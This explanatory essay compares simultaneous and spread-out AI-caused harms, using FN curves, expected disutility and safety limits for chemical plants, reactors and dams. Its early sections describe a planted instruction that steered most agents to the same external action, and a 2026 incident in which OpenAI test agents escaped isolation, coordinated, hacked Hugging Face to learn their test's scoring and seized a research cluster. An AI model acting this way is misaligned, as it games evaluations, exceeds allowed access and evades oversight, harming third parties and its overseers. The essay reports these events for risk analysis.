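# Why AI-caused harms that happen at once can count for more than the same harms spread over time

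## What is being compared: the same harms at once or spread out

People who assess dangerous technologies usually begin with expected harm, the average harm per year. They multiply the size of each possible outcome by its yearly probability and add up the results. A stretch of road on which one person dies every year has an expected harm of one death a year. So does a dam with a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a collapse that would kill 1,000 people. People have long disagreed about whether the two are equally bad. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) mentions nuclear engineers in the 1970s who saw the public accept everyday hazards but worry about rare disasters, and concluded that society gives large accidents extra weight. Some regulators do so openly by setting stricter limits for accidents with more victims, on graphs called FN curves.

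Artificial intelligence is a new case in the dispute because one AI model can run as thousands of agents (programs that act on their own towards a goal) in many organisations at once. A fleet is all the running copies of a model and the systems that rely on it, whoever operates them. If the copies share a flaw, it may appear in all of them within the same hour.

Harms count as simultaneous here when the next one happens before people have finished responding to the last, repairing its damage and learning from it. Two deaths a week apart can be simultaneous if investigators need a month to find the cause. Spread-out harms are the same in number and kind, but far enough apart for people to deal with them one by one.

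### Two comparisons

The question "is it worse all at once?" can be about timing or about risk. In the timing version, 1,000 people will certainly be harmed, either today or over the next ten years at a rate of about two a week, so only the dates differ. In the risk version, nobody knows how many people will be harmed, and the comparison is between two dangers with equal expected harm, one that would strike people singly and another that would strike a great many or none.

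An argument that applies to the timing comparison may not apply to the risk comparison, and vice versa. A shortage of hospital beds makes 1,000 injuries in one day worse than 1,000 over a decade, even if both outcomes are certain. A dislike of gambling with many lives is relevant only to the risk comparison, since it would apply just as much if the 1,000 victims of the bad outcome died on different days.

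The same wording is often used to compare accidents that have happened and to compare chances of accidents. Slovic and colleagues asked in 1984 how to weigh one accident that kills N people against N accidents that kill one person each, which sounds like a question about accidents that have already happened. Rheinberger and Treich turn it into a choice between N separate chances of one death and a single chance of N deaths. They use "catastrophe" to mean a "bunching of fatalities", and they leave open whether the deaths share a moment, a place or a cause.

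### A fleet of 1,000 agents

Suppose that each of 1,000 agents has a 0.1% chance per year of a failure that kills one person. In one case, the agents fail independently. In the other, they share a flaw, so either all of them fail together or none do.

| | Independent failures | One shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Average deaths per year | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation (typical distance from the average) | about 1 | about 32 |
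| Chance of a year with no deaths | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance of ten or more deaths in a year | about 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of ten years with no deaths | about 1 in 22,000 | 99% |

If each agent endangers one particular person, that person's individual risk (the yearly chance of being killed by the hazard) is 0.1% in both columns. So no potential victim has a selfish reason to prefer one fleet over the other.

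Real fleets will lie somewhere between fully independent and fully shared risk, but even a small shared risk makes very large losses much more likely. If nine-tenths of each agent's risk is its own and one-tenth comes from a flaw that affects the whole fleet at once, the average stays at one death a year, but the standard deviation rises from about 1 to about 10. The chance of a year with 1,000 deaths is then one in 10,000. With full independence, even a year with ten deaths would be about a thousand times less likely than that.

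In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) prove a general form of the claim that adding agents does not dilute a shared cause of harm. Both are researchers in the US Federal Reserve system, writing in their own name. In their model, a shock common to the whole fleet causes part of each agent's harm, and the rest is specific to that agent. They measure harm by expected shortfall, the average loss across the worst few per cent of cases. As the fleet grows, the agent-specific parts average out but the common part remains.

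If 1,000 agents fail independently, the worst 1% of years average about 4.4 deaths, which is 4.4 times the yearly mean. A million such agents would cause 1,000 deaths in an average year and about 1,080 in the worst 1% of years, only about 8% more. With a single shared failure, the worst 1% of years average 100 times the mean, whether there are a thousand agents or a million. The theorem describes how risk scales but gives no estimate of how often common shocks occur, and Nagaraj and Lee call their numbers illustrative.

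Economists call the shared-failure risk a mean-preserving spread of the independent one. Such a spread moves probability from middling outcomes to both better and worse ones without changing the average. In the example of the two fleets, probability moves away from years with one, two or three deaths. Most of it goes to years with none, and a very small part goes to the year with 1,000.

A mean-preserving spread is a stricter idea than greater variance (the square of the standard deviation). A mean-preserving spread never has a smaller variance, as *Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice* (2015) notes, but a risk can have a larger variance without being a mean-preserving spread. Suppose one risk has even chances of 0 and 20 deaths, and another has a 99% chance of 9 deaths and a 1% chance of 109. Both average 10 deaths, and neither is a spread of the other. The first has a slightly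 higher variance, so ranking by variance alone would make it the riskier one, even though it can never kill more than 20 people. Many people would reject that ranking.

Rheinberger and Treich define catastrophe aversion as a preference for the less spread-out distribution of death tolls when expected deaths are equal. Catastrophe acceptance is the opposite preference, and catastrophe neutrality is indifference. The definition leaves open which attitude is right, and there are examples that support each of the first two. The US President and Vice President fly separately, which makes it more likely that one of them dies in a crash but much less likely that both do. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four choosing among four aircraft, knowing that one is defective but not which. If they each take a different aircraft, one of them is certain to be on the defective one and the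 other three will mourn. If they fly together, they have a three-in-four chance of all arriving safely. Schelling thought they should fly together.

### Why copies of one model can fail together

Copies of a model have the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. An input that makes one copy go wrong will therefore tend to make the others go wrong too, though different instructions and some randomness in the output mean they won't all respond identically. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, call this "monoculture collapse", by analogy with a blight that destroys a farmer's only crop. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, distinguishes two ways it can happen. Bad behaviour can spread from agent to agent, or something in an environment that many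 agents share can trigger it in all of them.

Tests give some idea of how strong a shared trigger can be. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) draws on 38,452 recorded agent runs from two public test suites. In one suite, agents working on different tasks encountered the same planted instruction, and on average 84% of them took the same external action as a result. The lowest share for any planted instruction was 48%.

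Shared blind spots are harder to measure, because copies can also fail together when the task is hard. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports 18,000 trials in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents were copies of one small model, both failed in 90% of the trials in which at least one did. That model failed a little under 40% of the time, so if the copies had failed independently, both would have failed in only about 23% of the trials with any failure.

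However, the 90% figure overstates the effect of shared weights. Pairs of different models from different vendors overlapped in 79% of such trials, presumably because some tasks are hard for all models and because the second agent inherits the first one's mistakes. The odds ratio, a measure of association that is less distorted by differing failure rates, was still about seven times as large for two copies as for the mixed pairs. But the replacement models also differed from the original in ability, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of that difference from the effect of sharing a model.

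Variety between models gives only partial protection. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* describes a comparison of more than 350 language models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and the correlation was strongest among the largest and most accurate models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, still called the evidence of correlated failures in fleets in use limited.

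### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Five months later, many agents did go wrong together. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing the hacking skills of several of its models when agents in those tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Among 533 agents that had been in contact for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined quickly. The agents' chief aim was to learn how the test was scored. Most of them were copies of one unreleased model, and Greenblatt attributes roughly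 5% of the activity to a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The damage was modest for an attack of that size. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained limited private data, but data from OpenAI's customers was unaffected. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the models the public downloads. Hugging Face had to rebuild the compromised machines and replace the affected credentials. METR did not examine the extent of the compromise.

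These events lasted for days, yet they fit the definition of simultaneous harms. After the last activity against Hugging Face on 13 July, agents took over one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI did not connect the two until 20 July, so nobody there had learned from the first break-in before the next one.

The 90% figure needs careful interpretation because the 700 attackers were a small part of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched. Most of the agents that made contact had been stuck on impossible tasks and were already looking for ways to cheat. Anderson points out that this may have made them more willing to follow their peers. The incident is good evidence that copies in touch with one another can change their behavior together within hours. It is weaker evidence about copies that never communicate, since only a shared flaw or trigger could make them fail together.

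### Three kinds of reason

Suppose the shared flaw in the fleet of 1,000 kills 1,000 people in a day. This might be worse than 1,000 separate deaths because concentrated harm is worse in itself, even when the number of victims is the same and the concentration has no further effects. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* argues that N deaths harm society at least N times as much as one death. Other writers hold that a death counts the same whatever happens alongside it, and most surveys of the public have not found a stronger aversion to deaths that happen at once than to the same number spread out.

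Simultaneous harms can also count for more because they cause further harm. Ambulances run out, backups fail along with the systems they were supposed to replace, and businesses that escaped the failure lose their suppliers. If overloaded hospitals meant 500 more deaths, the shared-failure fleet would have an expected harm of 1.5 deaths a year instead of 1, and anyone who counted all the deaths would rank it as worse without giving catastrophes any extra weight. An analyst who includes those 500 deaths and then multiplies the total by a penalty for large accidents counts the overload twice, unless the penalty is justified on other grounds.

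Many examples mix these two reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths with the certainty of 200 deaths. The expected loss is 200 lives in both cases, but Sunstein wanted governments to give priority to the risk of the larger loss. However, 200 million people are about two-thirds of the US population, and a country that lost that many would lose much else besides their lives. A reader can therefore agree with Sunstein and still think that it doesn't matter in itself whether deaths happen at once.

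The remaining reason is that simultaneous harms leave no chance to learn from the first ones. Suppose all 1,000 agents carry the same flaw, but different events trigger it in each. There is a 63% chance that someone dies within the first year, and if engineers find and repair the flaw after the fifth death, they prevent the later ones. If one event triggers the flaw in every agent, all 1,000 deaths happen together, before engineers can repair it. A good record beforehand gives little reassurance, since a fleet with this risk has a 99% chance of running for ten years without a death.

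## How frequency–number curves weigh large accidents

The fleet with independent failures and the fleet with a shared flaw both kill one person a year on average, so justifying stricter rules for the second requires a measure that shows how large each accident is. Safety engineers usually use the FN curve, a graph of how often accidents kill at least a given number of people. Regulators can draw a limit on the same graph. The steeper the limit, the worse they consider one large accident compared with many small ones.

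### Building a curve

Take an imaginary chemical plant where three kinds of accident can kill people.

| Accident | Frequency per year | Deaths each time | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading-bay fire | 0.02 (once in 50 years) | 1 | 0.02 |
| Tank explosion | 0.002 (once in 500 years) | 5 | 0.01 |
| Toxic gas release | 0.0001 (once in 10,000 years) | 100 | 0.01 |

For each number N, the analyst adds up the frequencies of all accidents that kill N people or more, and the total is F(N). All three kinds of accident kill at least one person, so F(1) is 0.0221 a year. Only the explosion and the gas release kill two or more, so F is 0.0021 for every N from 2 to 5. Only the gas release kills more than five, so F is 0.0001 from 6 to 100 and zero after that. On a graph, F steps down from left to right. It can never go up, because every accident that kills at least six people also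 kills at least five.

Adding up F for every value of N gives the expected deaths per year. Here the sum is 0.0221 + (4 × 0.0021) + (95 × 0.0001) = 0.04, which matches the total of the table's last column. The method works because an accident with 100 deaths contributes to F(1), F(2) and so on up to F(100), so its frequency enters the sum 100 times.

Expected deaths therefore correspond to the area under the curve. But London Reconnections' *Transport vs other catastrophic risks* points out that this area is hard to judge by eye because both axes are logarithmic. The stretch from 10 to 100 deaths looks as wide as the stretch from 1 to 10, though it covers ten times as many values of N. In the example, the gas release looks negligible on the graph but adds as many expected deaths as the explosion.

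The curve also depends on what the analyst counts as one accident. Suppose a shared flaw makes 1,000 agents kill one person each on the same day. An analyst who records 1,000 accidents with one death each will draw the same curve as for the independent fleet. The two fleets' curves differ only if the analyst records all the deaths as one accident.

### From reactor leaks to death tolls

In 1967, the British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer proposed an influential limit, on a graph of this general type, for leaks of radioactive iodine from reactors. According to Griesmeyer and Okrent, in *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria*, the acceptable frequency fell as the leak grew, with a slope of 1.5 on logarithmic scales. A leak 100 times as large had to be 1,000 times as rare. The historian Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, writes that Farmer drew the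 curve this way because he believed the public was more averse to one large accident than to many small ones. Later British papers used a slope of 1, which removed the extra penalty for large leaks.

Farmer's graph, a forerunner of the FN curve, set a limit for each possible accident separately, whereas an FN curve adds together the frequencies of all accidents above a given size. Lindell warned in *Critical views on the application of some methods for evaluating accident probabilities* that people sometimes misread boundary lines like Farmer's as showing the actual probabilities of accidents.

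The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) put deaths on the horizontal axis of its curves. It compared 100 nuclear reactors with other hazards, including fires, explosions, dam failures and air crashes, and estimated that the non-nuclear hazards were about 10,000 times more likely to kill large numbers of people. The curves left out cancers that would appear years after a reactor accident. The study did not judge whether the nuclear risk was acceptable.

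In 1979, G. H. Kinchin of the UK Atomic Energy Authority proposed limits on death tolls. Kinchin thought the total risk of early deaths from Britain's reactors could reasonably be roughly comparable with the risk from meteorites, and gave each of an assumed 100 reactors a hundredth of that total. Kinchin's limit for delayed deaths, such as those from cancer, was 30 times looser.

### What the slope does

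A criterion line, the limit that a regulator draws on an FN graph, usually has the form F = C/N^a. The constant C is the highest acceptable frequency of accidents with at least one death. On logarithmic scales the line is straight with slope −a, since log F = log C − a log N. A system passes if its whole FN curve lies on or below the line.

Suppose C is 0.1 and there are two plants. In one, the only possible accident kills one person and happens 0.1 times a year. In the other, the only possible accident kills 100 people and happens 0.001 times a year. Both have 0.1 expected deaths a year.

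With a = 1, the limit is 0.1 for one death and 0.1/100 = 0.001 for 100 deaths, so both plants lie on the line. With a = 2, the limit for one death is still 0.1, but for 100 deaths it falls to 0.1/10,000 = 0.00001, so the second plant exceeds its limit by a factor of 100. With Farmer's slope of 1.5, it would exceed its limit by a factor of 10.

A slope of 1 is therefore neutral between large and small accidents when each system has only one type of accident, and only a steeper line penalises large accidents more. If C is one death a year, both fleets lie on the line with slope 1, but with a slope of 2 the fleet with the shared flaw exceeds the limit by a factor of 1,000. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a textbook chapter, calls a slope of 1 "risk neutral" and a slope of 2 "risk averse". Regulators in different countries and industries have adopted different slopes.

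A penalty for size can also enter through C. Griesmeyer and Okrent describe a 1977 proposal by CIRIA, a British research association for the construction industry, in which the acceptable risk that a structure fails is inversely proportional to the number of people it endangers. That would be neutral on its own, but the formula also contains a factor for the type of structure, which is 0.05 for houses and offices and 0.005 for dams and places of assembly. The limit for a dam is therefore ten times stricter than the limit for an office block that endangers the same number of people. Because dams tend to endanger more people, the formula as a whole strongly penalizes large accidents.

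### The case against criterion lines

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, objected that such lines can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent decisions. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) summarises their reasoning. At each N, the system's frequency F(N) is divided by the limit at that N. The system passes if the largest of these ratios is no more than 1, and the rest of the curve has no influence on the result. A regulator who uses the line to choose between designs will pick the one whose largest ratio is smallest. Decision theorists call this a minimax rule, because it minimises a maximum.

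For example, suppose one plant can have both accidents from the comparison above, the one that kills a single person and the one that kills 100. Its expected deaths are 0.2 a year, twice those of a plant that can have only one of them. But on the line with slope 1, its largest ratio rises only from 1 to 1.01, because F(1) rises from 0.1 to 0.101. The operator could bring the plant within the limit by making the small accident 1% rarer, and its expected deaths would still be almost twice those of either single-accident plant, which only just met the limit.

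Høj's *F-N Criterion lines* gives a more extreme example with the limit 0.01/N. One system kills one person at a time, 0.01 times a year, so its FN curve touches the limit only at N = 1. Another system's curve touches the limit at every N from 1 to 1,000. Both are equally acceptable under this criterion, although the first has 0.01 expected deaths a year and the second has about 0.075, which is 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000).

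A line can reverse the ranking by expected deaths. Suppose a third system's only accidents kill 1,000 people each and happen at a rate of 2 in 100,000 a year. This system fails, because the limit for 1,000 deaths is 1 in 100,000 a year. Yet it has 0.02 expected deaths a year, about a quarter as many as the system with 0.075 that passed.

The figure of 0.075 depends on where the curve stops. Each tenfold increase in the size of the largest possible accident adds about 0.023 expected deaths a year to a curve that follows this line. A line with slope 1 therefore limits expected deaths only if the regulator also caps the size of accidents. With a slope of 2 and the same C, expected deaths would stay below about 0.016 a year however far the curve extended. A slope of 1 is neutral between single accident types, but it can be very lenient for a system with accidents of many sizes.

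Evans and Verlander considered inconsistency the more serious fault. They argued that if two systems are each just tolerable, the two together should also be just tolerable under a limit equal to the sum of the separate limits. Evans and Høj test this with a limit of 1/N. One system has accidents that kill 10 people at a rate of 0.1 a year, and the other has accidents that kill 100 people at a rate of 0.01 a year, so each is exactly at its limit. The combined limit is 2/N, which allows 0.2 accidents a year with at least 10 deaths, but the pair has only 0.11. The ratio of frequency to limit is highest at this point, at 0.55, so the pair appears to be well within its limit.

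The owner of both plants could therefore let every accident become 80% more frequent and the pair would still pass, although each plant would fail by a wide margin if the regulator judged it alone. Keeping the limit at 1/N for the pair does not help, because two plants that are tolerable separately then become intolerable together. Either way, the result depends on what the regulator counts as one system.

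### Weighting deaths and adding them up

Evans and Verlander proposed that regulators instead minimise expected disutility. Disutility is a number for how bad an outcome is, and it can grow faster than the number of deaths. To calculate expected disutility, the analyst multiplies each accident's disutility by its frequency and adds up the results. One common choice of disutility for an accident with N deaths is N^g, where a larger exponent g gives more weight to large accidents.

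For an accident that kills 100 people, different exponents give these weights:

| Exponent g | Equivalent number of single-death accidents | Weight of each death | Expected disutility at 0.001 accidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1.4 | about 630 | 6.3 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 100 | 10 |

When a system has only one type of accident, a limit on expected disutility gives the same result as a criterion line whose slope equals g, because requiring frequency to be at most C/N^a is the same as requiring frequency times N^a to be at most C. The two methods give different results when there are several types, because the limit applies to the sum of their disutilities, while the line tests only the type whose frequency is highest relative to what the line allows. Adding disutilities also removes the inconsistency between separate and combined judgments, because if two plants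 each exactly meet their threshold, the pair exactly meets the sum of the thresholds.

If g is 1, the system that failed the 0.01/N limit is clearly better than the one that passed, with 0.02 expected deaths against 0.075. If g is 1.4, it is still better, with an expected disutility of about 0.32 against 0.52. If g is 2, the two are almost equal, at about 20 each. So even someone who gives each death in a 1,000-death accident 1,000 times the weight of a single death would have little reason to approve one system and reject the other.

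Expected disutility doesn't determine what the exponent g should be, and few people would accept the implications of high values. Høj starts from a value of 7 million Swiss francs for preventing one death. With an exponent of 2, each death in a 1,000-death accident would be worth 7 billion francs, and the accident would count as costing nearly 7 trillion francs more than 1,000 separate deaths. With an exponent of 3, the additional cost would be about 7,000 trillion francs, while the world's yearly output is less than 100 trillion. Høj recommends estimating the indirect consequences of large accidents directly instead of using an exponent to represent them.

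Surveys give little support for a large g. Rheinberger and Treich cite a study of choices about road accidents that estimated an exponent of 0.84. With that exponent, one accident with 100 deaths counts about as much as 48 accidents with one death each. Road accidents are familiar, though, and people may feel differently about a nuclear accident or a failure of AI systems.

The TU Delft chapter also describes a proposal by Dutch flood experts for a national limit on the expected number of deaths per year plus three times the standard deviation. The fleet with independent failures scores about 4 on this measure, and the fleet with the shared flaw scores about 96. The measure penalises concentration heavily but, like ranking by variance, it can favour the risk with the far larger worst case.

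### Uncertain frequencies

To draw an FN curve or calculate expected disutility, analysts need a frequency for every accident. They can often get one from records for small accidents, but there is usually little or no operating experience of the largest, so they have to estimate those frequencies from models of how accidents might happen.

Such models have sometimes produced very different answers. Wellock describes a dispute around 1970 over the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down when something went wrong. General Electric, which built reactors, put it at less than one in 400 trillion, while staff at the US Atomic Energy Commission put the chance that shutdown systems would fail at about one in 1,000. One reason for the higher figure was that a single cause, such as a fire or a manufacturing defect, could disable all the backups at once. A manufacturing defect had already disabled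 the shutdown relays of a West German reactor.

The *Reactor Safety Study* gave margins of error of a factor of five either way for the frequencies of nuclear accidents and a factor of four either way for the numbers of deaths. According to a later NRC history, the executive summary nonetheless presented the low probabilities with more confidence than the data justified. Errors in the death toll matter more when the line is steeper. If an accident kills four times as many people as expected, its permitted frequency falls fourfold on a line with slope 1 but sixteenfold on a line with slope 2.

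Bedford (2013), in *Decision Making for Group Risk Reduction*, showed that the usual expected disutility with a single exponent is insensitive to this uncertainty. The calculation uses only the average frequency, whether that average is well established or a compromise between widely different guesses. Suppose engineers know that one plant has a 100-death accident once in 1,000 years on average. At another, they think there is a 1% chance of a hidden flaw that would cause such an accident every ten years, and otherwise no risk. Both plants have an average frequency of 0.001 a year, so they have the same expected disutility for any given g.

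Over 50 years, however, the first plant has about a 5% chance of at least one accident, and the second about 1%. But if nobody intervenes after the first accident, the chance of two or more is about 0.1% for the first plant and about 1% for the second. An AI fleet that may or may not have a shared flaw is more like the second plant.

Bedford argued that earlier writers had confused two attitudes. Disaster aversion is a special dislike of accidents with many deaths, which the exponent g expresses. Risk aversion concerns uncertainty about the outcome more generally, and the usual disutility does not include it. Bedford proposed a family of disutilities with a separate parameter for each attitude, which can account for uncertainty about frequencies as well as the size of accidents. Regulators who use it must make a second value judgment, and they must still say how uncertain they are.

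According to Griesmeyer and Okrent, a British writer named Bowen proposed in 1975 to keep the ordinary frequency limit for potential disasters but demand much greater confidence, about 99%, that a plant met it. Bowen argued against setting lower limits because nobody could easily show that a plant complied with them. After a disaster, Bowen noted, it would be hard to tell whether people had been unlucky or had accepted an analysis that badly underestimated the risk.

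Defenders of criterion lines can accept much of this criticism and still use the lines to screen for systems that need closer study. The TU Delft chapter describes the Dutch line for industrial sites as a reference within a broader assessment. Authorities must justify any breach of the line and must also explain why the risk is acceptable when a site stays below it. Britain's Health and Safety Executive used rough estimates of societal risk in a similar way. Its *Societal risk seminar* (2009) reports that the agency assessed all major-hazard sites this way between 2001 and 2004 and found about 55 likely to need revised policies on nearby development and on-site safety.

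When the line is used this way, wrongly failing a system does less damage, because the result is further study rather than a ban. The bigger problem is that the line can pass a system it should fail. A regulator who examined only the systems that crossed the 0.01/N line would study the one with 0.02 expected deaths a year and overlook the one with 0.075. The regulator could catch this error by also calculating expected deaths, which requires no data beyond the FN curve.

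## Limits set for chemical plants, nuclear reactors and dams

A criterion line with slope 1 gives every death the same weight, so regulators who want to give more weight to deaths in large accidents need a steeper line or some other rule. Dutch and Swiss authorities have used steeper lines for chemical plants. The US nuclear regulator adopted goals that don't depend on how many people die together. American and Australian dam agencies mostly use slope 1 but treat failures that could kill very many people separately. Yet several of these agencies present their limits as a response to society's aversion to large accidents.

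### Chemical plants

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) set a limit at a single point. If an accident at an industrial site could kill 50 or more people, HSE regards the risk as intolerable when the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. A single point has no slope, so the limit doesn't specify how much rarer an accident with 500 deaths should be. A line with slope 1 through the point would allow such an accident once in 50,000 years, and a line with slope 2 would allow it once in 500,000 years.

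HSE has also used a screening method that gives extra weight to accidents with many deaths. This method, the risk integral, is the kind of weighted sum that Evans and Verlander recommended in place of criterion lines. It raises the number of deaths in each accident to the power of 1.4, so an accident with 50 deaths counts as much as about 240 accidents with one death each. Each of the 50 deaths therefore has nearly five times the weight of a death that happens alone.

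The Dutch guide value for chemical sites is F = 0.001/N², where F is the yearly frequency of accidents with N or more deaths and N is at least ten. It allows ten or more deaths once in 100,000 years, 100 or more once in 10 million years and 1,000 or more once in a billion years. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which owns dams, compared national limits in its *Rationale Used to Develop Reclamation’s Dam Safety Public Protection Guidelines* (2011) and took the exponent of 2 as a sign that the Dutch are more averse to large accidents than most other societies.

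However, the Dutch line was never a strict limit. Since 2024, a new planning law has shifted the emphasis to "attention areas" around hazardous sites, where a fire, an explosion or a toxic cloud could kill people even indoors. Local authorities must consider extra protection inside these areas. The boundaries depend on how far heat, blast or gas would reach, not on how many people live there.

Switzerland's criteria for major accidents also have a slope of 2. Hong Kong's upper limit for hazardous installations is 0.001/N, which has a slope of 1 and is therefore neutral about accident size up to 1,000 deaths. Hong Kong treats the risk of any larger accident as unacceptable, however rare.

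### Nuclear reactors

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, adopted two numerical safety goals in 1986. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of dying soon after a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other kinds of accident. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. These limits are roughly 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million a year.

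Both goals concern the average risk to one person, so the number of neighbours makes no difference. Suppose a reactor has a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of an accident that would kill everyone within a mile. It would meet the first goal whether 100 or 10,000 people lived there, although expected deaths would be 100 times higher with 10,000. A line with slope 1 would at least require the accident to be 100 times rarer at the more populated site.

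The same policy statement suggested a guideline that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation. NRC staff struggled to define "large" consistently with the other goals, and the Commission ended the effort in 1993. The agency has since used working limits of about 1 in 10,000 a year for damage to a reactor's core and 1 in 100,000 a year for a large release that begins before people nearby have left.

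British nuclear inspectors have a target that covers all accidents at a site that would kill 100 or more people, whether at once or eventually through cancer. Their basic level is 1 in 100,000 a year, and their objective is 1 in 10 million. Like HSE's point for chemical plants, the target has no slope, so the same levels apply to an accident with 100 deaths and one with 10,000.

The British target applies to a whole site, while the American working limits apply to each reactor. The difference matters when one event can damage several reactors. Suppose three reactors on one site each have a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of core damage, which meets the American limit. If the causes are independent, the chance that all three are damaged in the same year is one in a trillion. If the only cause is a tsunami that always damages all three cores, the chance is 1 in 10,000.

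In March 2011, a tsunami cut off power at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and three reactors melted down within days. A year later, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered American plants to prepare for losing power and normal cooling at all the reactors on a site at the same time, with enough equipment and staff to respond at every reactor. It made the requirement a permanent regulation in 2019. The rule covered the capacity to respond and did not change the numerical goals for individual reactors.

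### How engineers estimate the risk from a dam

Three US federal agencies have published numerical limits for dams. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates hydropower dams owned by companies, cities and other non-federal bodies. It published its limits in *Risk-Informed Decision Making Guidelines* (2016) and still lists them among its risk guidelines in *About Risk-Informed Decision Making (RIDM)*. The Bureau of Reclamation, which has 360 dams and dikes in the western states whose failure could do serious harm, revised its limits in *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022). The US Army Corps of Engineers, which also has dams, has its own limits.

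All three begin with potential failure modes, each a sequence of events that could take a dam from normal operation to an uncontrolled release of water. In an example from the Bureau of Reclamation, water seeps through cracked rock beside a dam and carries soil away. Nothing in the ground filters the soil or plugs the leak, so a hollow grows until it connects the reservoir with the downstream side. Attempts to stop the leak fail, and the top of the dam collapses.

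The engineers divide the story of how the dam could fail into steps and estimate the probability of each step, given that the earlier ones have happened. Multiplying these probabilities gives the annualized failure probability, the yearly chance that the dam fails in this way. Engineers can use published methods to estimate how often floods and earthquakes occur. For the later steps, a team of experts usually has to judge the probabilities, and a facilitator challenges unreasonable answers.

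The agencies then estimate how many people would die, based mostly on how severe the flood would be and how much warning people would get. The Bureau of Reclamation bases its death rates on about 60 floods and dam failures over a century, none of which involved the sudden flooding of a very large city. There is therefore the least evidence about the disasters that a size penalty would affect most. When a dam fails during a flood, the agencies count only the additional deaths, since some people might have drowned even if the dam had held.

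Annualized life loss is the agencies' name for the dam's expected deaths per year, added up over all its failure modes.

### A dam with two failure modes

An imaginary dam can fail through erosion or in an earthquake. In one year out of ten, the reservoir rises high enough for erosion to start. In such a year, there is a 1% chance that erosion begins, a 50% chance that nothing in the dam stops it and a 10% chance that the engineers on site fail to stop it. The chance of failure through erosion is therefore 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.00005 a year. Erosion takes time, so most people downstream escape and ten die.

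An earthquake strong enough to break the dam happens once in 10,000 years and has a 1% chance of breaking it, so the probability of this failure is 0.000001 a year. If the dam breaks, there is no warning and 800 people die.

| | Erosion | Earthquake | Whole dam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure probability per year | 0.00005 | 0.000001 | 0.000051 |
| Deaths if it happens | 10 | 800 | |
| Annualized life loss | 0.0005 | 0.0008 | 0.0013 |

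FERC's limits for such a dam include a yearly chance of failure below 1 in 10,000 and a yearly chance below 1 in 10,000 that a failure kills the person most at risk. This dam meets both limits, and its total yearly chance of failure is about half the maximum allowed.

The FN curve must also stay below a line with slope 1 that starts at 0.001 a year for one death. The dam passes this test too. Its yearly frequency of accidents with ten or more deaths is 0.000051, below the limit of 0.0001, and its frequency of accidents with 800 or more deaths is 0.000001, below the limit of 0.00000125.

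But FERC also requires annualized life loss to be below 0.001, and this dam's is 0.0013. Each failure mode would be acceptable alone, and the FN curve doesn't show that together they exceed the limit. Evans and Verlander found this weakness in criterion lines, and FERC avoids it by also checking expected deaths.

The agencies disagree about which graph is more useful. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Governance and Guidelines* (2019), a chapter of a manual it shares with the Corps, plots an example dam with three failure modes on both kinds of graph. The FN curve shows that different failures could kill from 15 to 225 people, but not which failure mode is responsible. The other graph has a separate point for each failure mode, at its probability and number of deaths, and shows that the first contributes most of the risk. The Bureau uses only the second graph, while the Corps uses both.

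The Bureau of Reclamation plots the whole dam as one point on its graph, based on the dam's total failure probability and total annualized life loss. For the imaginary dam, this point is at about 25 deaths, the average over all failures, though neither failure kills 25 people. The Bureau warns against reading anything into this figure, because a dam cannot fail in an "average" way.

Suppose the owner can afford only one repair. A filter would make failure through erosion ten times less likely and reduce annualized life loss from 0.0013 to 0.00085. Strengthening the dam would halve the chance of failure in an earthquake and reduce annualized life loss to 0.0009. Either repair satisfies the limit, and at equal cost the filter is slightly better because it prevents more expected deaths. Under HSE's risk integral, however, strengthening the dam is much better. With an exponent of 1.4, it removes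 about 45% of the weighted risk, while the filter removes only about 9%. The choice of exponent can therefore determine whether an owner spends money on preventing the failure that kills ten people or the one that kills 800.

### Going below the line

Most of these systems also require owners to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), even when it is within the limit. Owners must keep reducing it until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. FERC expects owners to bring a risk of 0.001 lives a year or more below that level whatever it costs, except in extraordinary circumstances. Between 0.001 and 0.00001, the risk is tolerable only if it is ALARP. Below 0.00001, it is generally tolerable, though owners should still look for worthwhile improvements.

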